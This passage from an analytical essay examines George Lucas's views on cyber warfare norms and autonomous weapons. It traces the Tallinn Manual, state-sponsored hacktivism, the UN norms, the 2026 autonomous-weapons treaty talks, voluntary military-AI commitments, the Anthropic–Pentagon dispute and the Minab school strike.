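Anderson and Waxman had suggested the Tallinn Manual as a model for standards on autonomous weapons, but Lucas used it as an example of what not to do. In *State-Sponsored Hacktivism and the Advent of "Soft War"* (2014), he called its failure to win wide acceptance beyond NATO countries "spectacular". He admired the lawyers who wrote it, but thought they were extending the law of war and criminal law to activities that were not quite war or crime. These activities were closer to espionage, which international law does not explicitly address. Changing that would require the consent of governments that did not want new law. He remarked that opposition to new law was the one cyber issue on which the United States, Russia and China seemed to agree.

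He had been more hopeful about treaties in 2011, when he told his Oxford audience that serious cyber weapons would remain under state control and were therefore "amenable to governance, treaty regulation". By 2014 he saw those states' opposition as a formidable obstacle.

In the book he added that the Manual had not come from authentic reflection among practitioners. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins (2017), who reviewed the book, summarised the complaint as being that the drafters had not listened to the people the Manual was supposed to govern, especially those outside NATO and its allies. The complaint has some merit, but the lawyers had set out to explain how existing law applied, not to negotiate an agreement between governments. A second edition in 2017 also covered peacetime operations, which dealt with part of Lucas's objection. *Cyber Ethics*, an essay on hybrid warfare, gives a simpler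 explanation for the lack of binding rules: the great cyber powers see no advantage in strict legal limits. If that is right, a better drafting process would not have helped much.

### State-sponsored hacktivism

Hacktivists break into or disrupt computer systems for political ends. Lucas argued that governments had begun to copy them. He defined state-sponsored hacktivism as cyber attacks meant to impose the attacker's political will on an adversary. Jenkins quoted him as placing it "just under the threshold of full attribution and response".

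One of his examples was a series of attacks on American banks in September 2012. A group calling itself the Cyber Fighters of Izz ad-Din al-Qassam said it was protesting against an anti-Islamic film on YouTube. Lucas noticed that the targets were mainly banks that had complied with U.S. sanctions on Iran. The group also used the same Twitter account as the supposedly separate group that had wiped computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco a month earlier. He inferred that both groups might be fronts for the Iranian government, retaliating for Stuxnet and other malware. The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, and he presented his inference as a supposition.

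Experts had predicted that cyber attacks would burst dams and crash aircraft, but states were instead stealing files, blocking websites and spreading disinformation. In 2019, Lucas took this as an encouraging sign that norms of restraint were emerging. In the same essay, though, he said that these less destructive attacks were cheaper, easier and harder to trace than another Stuxnet, and that most nations could not have built a Stuxnet anyway. A state that avoids destructive attacks because it can't carry them out is not following a norm. Distinguishing restraint from inability would require cases in which a state had a destructive weapon ready, expected to gain from using it, and held back.

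He was also less firm about civilian targets than his six conditions suggest. In the 2017 chapter he asked, but did not answer, whether attacks that merely deny access to banks or civil infrastructure might deserve a "more tolerant regime". If so, his verdict on Estonia would need reconsidering.

Lucas was right that state-sponsored hacktivism would become important. He finished the book in 2015, before Russia interfered in the 2016 U.S. election, and later joked that Vladimir Putin had handled its publicity. The reviews were mostly favourable. *Tomorrows arsenal*, a review in *Science*, called the book "eloquent, substantive, and original". A reviewer in *The Christian Century*, however, thought it did not fully address the complexities of state-sponsored hacktivism.

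### Agreement in general and disagreement about cases

Jenkins admired the book but doubted Lucas's central claim that the major powers, including Russia and China, were "stumbling, blindly and inadvertently, toward a consensus" on permissible conduct. He thought this consensus may be superficial, because states can all accept that attacks must be proportionate and still disagree about which attacks meet that standard. In his view, this had already happened in cyberspace.

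Lucas and Langner both accepted that attacks should be discriminate, but they reached opposite conclusions about Stuxnet. Lucas judged it by what it did to its target, while Langner judged it by where else it spread. A government defending its own operation would be even freer to choose the measure that suited it.

Lucas does not seem to have answered Jenkins directly. He came closest in *Prospects for Peace in the Cyber Domain*, where he granted that critics might find his account of norms a thin conception of morality and said he could not quarrel with them. He argued that the only alternative to nurturing these fragile norms was to force everyone to comply, at the cost of the freedom and privacy that make the internet valuable.

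This does not address the problem of applying a shared principle. Judges give meaning to a vague statute case by case, but cyber conflict has no judge whose decisions both sides accept. States also often deny that they carried out an attack, which makes it hard for them to argue openly about whether it was proportionate. Both facts weaken an argument Lucas could have made, that disagreements narrow as cases accumulate.

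Jenkins was also uneasy about the book's last chapters, in which Lucas gave a qualified defence of the NSA's mass surveillance as preventive self-defence. Lucas relied on rigorous oversight to prevent abuse, but Jenkins pointed out that the court that approves U.S. foreign intelligence surveillance had rejected fewer than one in a thousand requests. Lucas described such surveillance as part of a "new norm of responsible state behavior", but the agency had kept it secret until Edward Snowden leaked it, so the public had no chance to reflect on it and accept it first.

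### The "devolution" of cyber norms

By the time of his 2023 book, Lucas was more pessimistic. In the chapter "The Devolution of Norms in Cyber Warfare From Stuxnet to SolarWinds", he wrote of a "regrettable degradation" in what had seemed to him a moderately hopeful trend of adversaries choosing their targets more carefully and avoiding indiscriminate physical damage. His evidence included WannaCry, the NotPetya malware of 2017, and an attack on Israel's water systems, allegedly by Iranian operators. He also discussed ransomware attacks by Russia-based criminals on an American fuel pipeline and a meat company.

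These cases do not support the conclusion equally well. In the SolarWinds operation, which became public in December 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software, then spied on selected customers. The operation was enormous, but it was espionage and caused less physical damage than Stuxnet. NotPetya is much stronger evidence, because its makers aimed it at Ukraine and it destroyed data at companies around the world, which is close to what Langner had feared. The attack on water systems matters most for Lucas's theory, because it threatened the kind of physical harm to civilians that he thought states had learned to avoid.

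In the chapter, Lucas therefore withdraws his earlier claim that conduct was improving. He keeps his method, still setting out to identify and codify whatever norms had emerged "notwithstanding" the disappointing record. But if norms come from practice, worse practice ought to produce worse norms. To call the change a decline, Lucas needs a standard that does not depend on what states currently do, presumably just war theory.

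### The United Nations norms and recent conduct

Governments have also written their own cyber norms. In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for peacetime. Under two of them, states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. All UN members endorsed the norms in 2021, and CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms* describes them as "politically binding", although they create no new legal duties. In July 2025 the members agreed to set up a permanent forum to continue the discussions.

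These norms are a useful test of Lucas's explanation for the Tallinn Manual's failure. Russia and China helped to write them, so nobody can dismiss them as a NATO project. They won the worldwide acceptance that the Manual lacked, which supports Lucas, but that acceptance has not ensured compliance. In April 2025 hackers opened a valve at a Norwegian dam, and Norwegian authorities later blamed Russian hackers. Wydra reports in a law review that the dam released about 7 million litres of water over four hours and that the breach was attributed to a weak password. In December 2025 attackers hit Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats homes for nearly half a million people, but failed to cut off the heat or power. Poland's prime minister blamed groups linked to Russian intelligence in January 2026.

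Ukraine has also tested the limits. According to an article in Lawfare, it has attacked civilian infrastructure and enlisted hacktivists and foreign volunteers while defending itself against Russia. The UN's peacetime norms do not settle what Ukraine may do in that war, but attacks on civilian infrastructure do not meet Lucas's condition that targets be purely military.

Analysts disagree about the remedy. In *The SolarWinds Wake-Up Call*, Chertoff, Reddy and Klimburg (2020) argued that the hack showed why governments can't rely on a treaty and should cooperate to uphold the norms they already have. Kello (2021) thought existing law and norms were inadequate to prevent cyber conflict, and that Western governments had repeatedly failed to punish attackers. These two positions are partly compatible, since upholding a norm may well mean punishing those who break it. Brent, in *Geopolitics keeps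 overruling cyber norms, so what’s the alternative?*, was more pessimistic and treated cyber weapons as built into governments' strategies.

Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) found that frameworks such as the UN norms often lack clarity, practical guidance for operators, or means of enforcement. Lucas's practitioners could in principle supply the clarity and guidance by writing down which kinds of target and damage they regard as off limits. Enforcement is harder, because the states that would have to impose penalties also run cyber operations and may not want to rule out the same actions for themselves.

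## The case for a binding treaty and the record since 2013

Some advocates of a treaty doubted that autonomous weapons could ever obey the law. Others thought machines should not decide to kill even if they obeyed the law perfectly. Lucas answered both groups in the same short essay, sometimes only in a footnote.

### The advocates' arguments and Lucas's replies

Noel Sharkey made the technical case in *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010). To attack lawfully, a machine must tell civilians from fighters, but the law gives programmers no usable definition, since the 1977 protocol essentially describes a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant. A camera may detect a man with a rifle, but he could be a fighter, a farmer guarding his goats, or someone about to surrender. Sharkey thought proportionality was harder still, because there is no agreed scale for weighing military advantage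 against civilian lives that engineers could program.

Lucas treated Sharkey's dispute with Arkin as one about "machine morality", which he considered speculative and largely irrelevant. This misses much of Sharkey's point, which was about obeying the law. But elsewhere in the essay, Lucas asked why engineers should not build to the legal standard if they can and otherwise "desist until they succeed". If Sharkey is right about the machines, that rule forbids anyone to use them. The practical disagreement is then about who decides that a machine is ready. Lucas would leave this to the makers and armed forces that test it, while a treaty would let other governments set the limits.

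Human Rights Watch's 2012 report, *Losing Humanity*, added an argument about human feeling. In its example, a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it. The report also argued that soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and that a dictator with robots would not face such refusals. It added that if a robot killed unlawfully, it might be unfair to punish a commander who had not ordered the attack or a programmer who could not have foreseen it.

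Lucas's complaint that the report was weak on technical detail does not answer its point about dictators, which becomes stronger as the machines become more reliable. He relied on existing law for accountability, but the immunities that protect American military contractors suggest that Human Rights Watch had the stronger argument on that issue.

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Peter Asaro argued that, however well the machines work, people have a duty not to let one start using lethal force unless a human has judged the attack legitimate "in each and every case". He compared this requirement with due process in court, where people must interpret the rules, weigh ambiguous evidence and consider whether a rule fits the case.

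Lucas credited Asaro with Precept 6, on human oversight, in a footnote that misnames him Robert. But he left out Asaro's requirement of human judgment in every case, so the two agree less than the credit suggests.

Wendell Wallach's *Terminating the Terminator* (2013) proposed classifying lethal autonomous weapons as *mala in se*. Wallach argued that machines lack empathy and cannot discriminate between targets or judge proportionality, and that nobody can hold a machine responsible for a death. He wanted the U.S. president to begin by declaring that such weapons violate the existing laws of war. That would have been one government stating a norm, so his first step was closer to soft law than Lucas's reply suggests.

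Lucas replied that the analogy with accepted examples, such as rape and biological weapons, was not obvious. This is a good objection to part of Wallach's case, because the complaint about discrimination would disappear if the machines improved, whereas rape is always wrong. That complaint therefore can't show that the machines are evil in themselves. Lucas also called the point about responsibility "largely discredited", presumably because he thought it enough that a person is accountable. He recognised that Wallach's classification would make his own argument about mission legality moot, because Precept 1 excludes weapons that are evil in themselves.

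### Whether there was a consensus to write down

Lucas believed there was "far more consensus among adversarial parties" than anyone had noticed. He inferred this from published debate, mostly among Western academics, lawyers and campaigners. That debate can show which points its participants no longer dispute, but not what the Russian or Chinese armed forces would accept.

A better test came in 2019, when the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the United States, Russia and China, endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The convention is a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The principles affirm that the law of armed conflict applies in full, and that people remain responsible because they cannot transfer accountability to machines. They also advise against describing the machines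 in human terms and against hampering peaceful uses of the technology.

Lucas had argued for all of this in 2013, so he was right that rivals could agree on a good deal, but they agreed only on the less contentious half of his list. The principles contain nothing like his claim that armed forces may have a duty to use autonomous machines. They also leave open how much control a person must have over each attack, which has been central to the treaty talks.

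### Whether practice restrains armed forces

Lucas expected good norms to emerge as practitioners reflected on their work. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) agreed that norms can emerge from practice but were much more worried about the result. They distinguished fundamental norms, which concern what is morally right, from procedural norms, such as efficiency, which concern what works well within an organisation. They argued that developing, testing and using weapons can produce procedural norms that gradually change what people take the fundamental norms to mean.

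Bode and Huelss's clearest example is speed. As machines process information faster, a human's slower response becomes a military disadvantage, which creates pressure to remove the human from the immediate decision. They cited Sharkey's scale of human control. At one end, a person deliberates about a specific target before attacking. Further along, a person picks from a program's list of suggested targets, or has a limited time to veto the program's choice. An armed force could move from deliberation to a time-limited veto and still say that it had human oversight, so the change might go unnoticed under Precept 6.

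They also warned that this happens out of public view and may make binding rules harder to agree on later. Armed forces that have already built their weapons around a short veto will be reluctant to accept a treaty that requires more.

The article mainly set out a programme of research and used remotely piloted drones as its example, so it establishes a risk more than a trend. Air defence provides some evidence for the trend. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust the software. Lucas could reply that armed forces learn from such accidents, but they have stronger reasons to learn from shooting down their own aircraft than from killing foreign civilians.

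### What the landmine ban achieved

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is the usual example of a ban that succeeded without the United States, Russia or China. Governments negotiated it outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members had agreed in 1996 only to tighten restrictions on the mines. India and Pakistan also stayed out of the 1997 treaty, but its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Landmine Monitor, which tracks the treaty, recorded about 9,000 casualties from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. Mine clearance and the end of some wars also contributed to this fall. Newer wars pushed the figure above 6,000 in 2024.

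The treaty also had some influence on the United States. In 2014 President Obama limited American use of these mines to the Korean peninsula. President Trump reversed that policy in 2020 and President Biden restored it in 2022, but in November 2024 Biden agreed to supply mines to Ukraine.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals had all taken effect by February 2026. All five countries border Russia, which has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension, and a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only after the war ends.

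This partly confirms Lucas's fear that states that ignore a ban will lead others to abandon it. But the damage to the rule of law in general was smaller than he predicted. The five departing states used the treaty's exit procedure, and more than 160 countries remain members.

The precedent is probably less favourable for autonomous weapons. Most members of the mine treaty could give up mines without losing much military strength, and much of the benefit came from the large number of ordinary armies that did so. Bode and Huelss named the United States, China, Israel, South Korea and Russia as key developers of autonomous weapons. A treaty without them could still restrain their customers and allies, but it would leave much of the problem unaddressed. Countries that feel threatened would also have more reason to leave the treaty if the weapons proved decisive.

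### The treaty talks up to November 2026

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In its disarmament committee, 164 states supported the first resolution, 5 opposed it and 8 abstained, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*. The number in favour was 161 in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026, the last figure coming from the same campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the 2024 resolution, while China, India, Israel and Ukraine were among those that abstained. The United States supported that resolution but opposed the one in 2025.

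These votes do not bind anyone, and a vote in favour is not necessarily a vote for a treaty. The 2025 resolution, for instance, asked the members of the Convention to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The campaign's November 2026 count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is a more direct measure of support for a treaty. It may still overstate that support, since JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) described the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

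A group of government experts did the drafting, under a 2023 mandate that left open whether the result would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and circulated successive drafts. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate on that basis, and a year later more than 70 supported doing so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defined lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Anderson and Waxman had expected definition to be a serious obstacle. Negotiators have now agreed on wording, but they might still disagree about which weapons it covers.

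The Convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it open negotiations on a binding protocol. A majority backed them, but the Convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes a former International Atomic Energy Agency official as saying the dispute was over the European Union's speaking rights.

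The fullest account of the last night of the talks is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. The supporters first gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, the draft still required states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three. Under the final text, the experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding.

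The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement" (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026).

Lucas was right that important states would not accept a ban. He expected lawless states to ignore one, but in Geneva Russia resisted even a commitment to negotiate, which suggests that it thought a treaty might harm its interests. The two main opponents also held positions close to Lucas's. JURIST reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient.

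Supporters could still negotiate outside the Convention, as they did over landmines, and Deen's source thought they were increasingly prepared to do so if it remained blocked.

### Voluntary commitments on military AI

Governments have made several voluntary commitments of the kind Lucas wanted. In January 2023, the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons. The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI the same year, and the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

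| Commitment | Who joined | What it asks | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States but not China or Russia | Legal reviews, senior oversight of the riskiest uses, training, testing, and the ability to switch off a malfunctioning system | No inspections or penalties |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Responsible use and further discussion | Too general to check |
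| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Legal compliance and appropriate human involvement | No monitoring body |
| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China | Twenty principles, including human responsibility, clear chains of command and testing | Voluntary sharing of information where national security allows |
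| Directive 3000.09, 2023 revision | The U.S. Department of Defense | Appropriate human judgment over the use of force, realistic testing, and senior review before development and again before fielding | Internal reviews and reports to Congress |

The summits do not support the idea that voluntary norms attract states that reject treaties. China stopped endorsing the summit texts after the first one and the United States after the second, although neither text created legal duties. A state can also join a voluntary agreement and do very little. The Political Declaration originally called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage from the version it opened for endorsement in November 2023.

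The Netherlands has since brought a resolution on military AI to the General Assembly. According to a United Nations transcript, the resolution had 63 co-sponsors and proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The Dutch representative said the process did not presume a fixed endpoint.

Directive 3000.09 has more effect, because officials and officers must follow it as an order. But it does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. A later secretary could also rewrite the directive. Congress has therefore required the Pentagon by law to notify the defence committees of changes to the directive and, through 2029, to report to them regularly on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, including any waivers. Some outsiders can use these reports to check on the Pentagon only because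 the law requires them.

### The Anthropic dispute and the Minab strike

Lucas also placed responsibility on the people who make military technology. Under Precept 7, a company that doubts its product can meet the Arkin test should not supply it as an autonomous weapon. A supplier tried to set a limit of this kind in 2026, when the American company Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

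The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

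The case shows how a powerful customer can punish a supplier for insisting on limits, though it does not settle whether Anthropic's limits were the right ones. Lucas's precepts require developers to exercise their own judgment but do not protect a developer who refuses a government's terms. A competitor may also accept the contract that the developer turned down. A rule that bound all suppliers, or the customer itself, would deal with both problems.

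The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, which raises the question of accountability. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, described how Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people may have worked on different targets at once.

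The cause of the school strike is much less certain. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

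If a person did approve the attack, it did not involve an autonomous weapon, and a treaty limited to such weapons would not have covered it. The attack would also have formally satisfied Precept 6, because the precept does not specify how much time or information the human needs. Precept 6 also states that the operators remain accountable, but nobody outside the government can apply that rule without knowing who approved the target, what the software showed them, and which warnings they had received.
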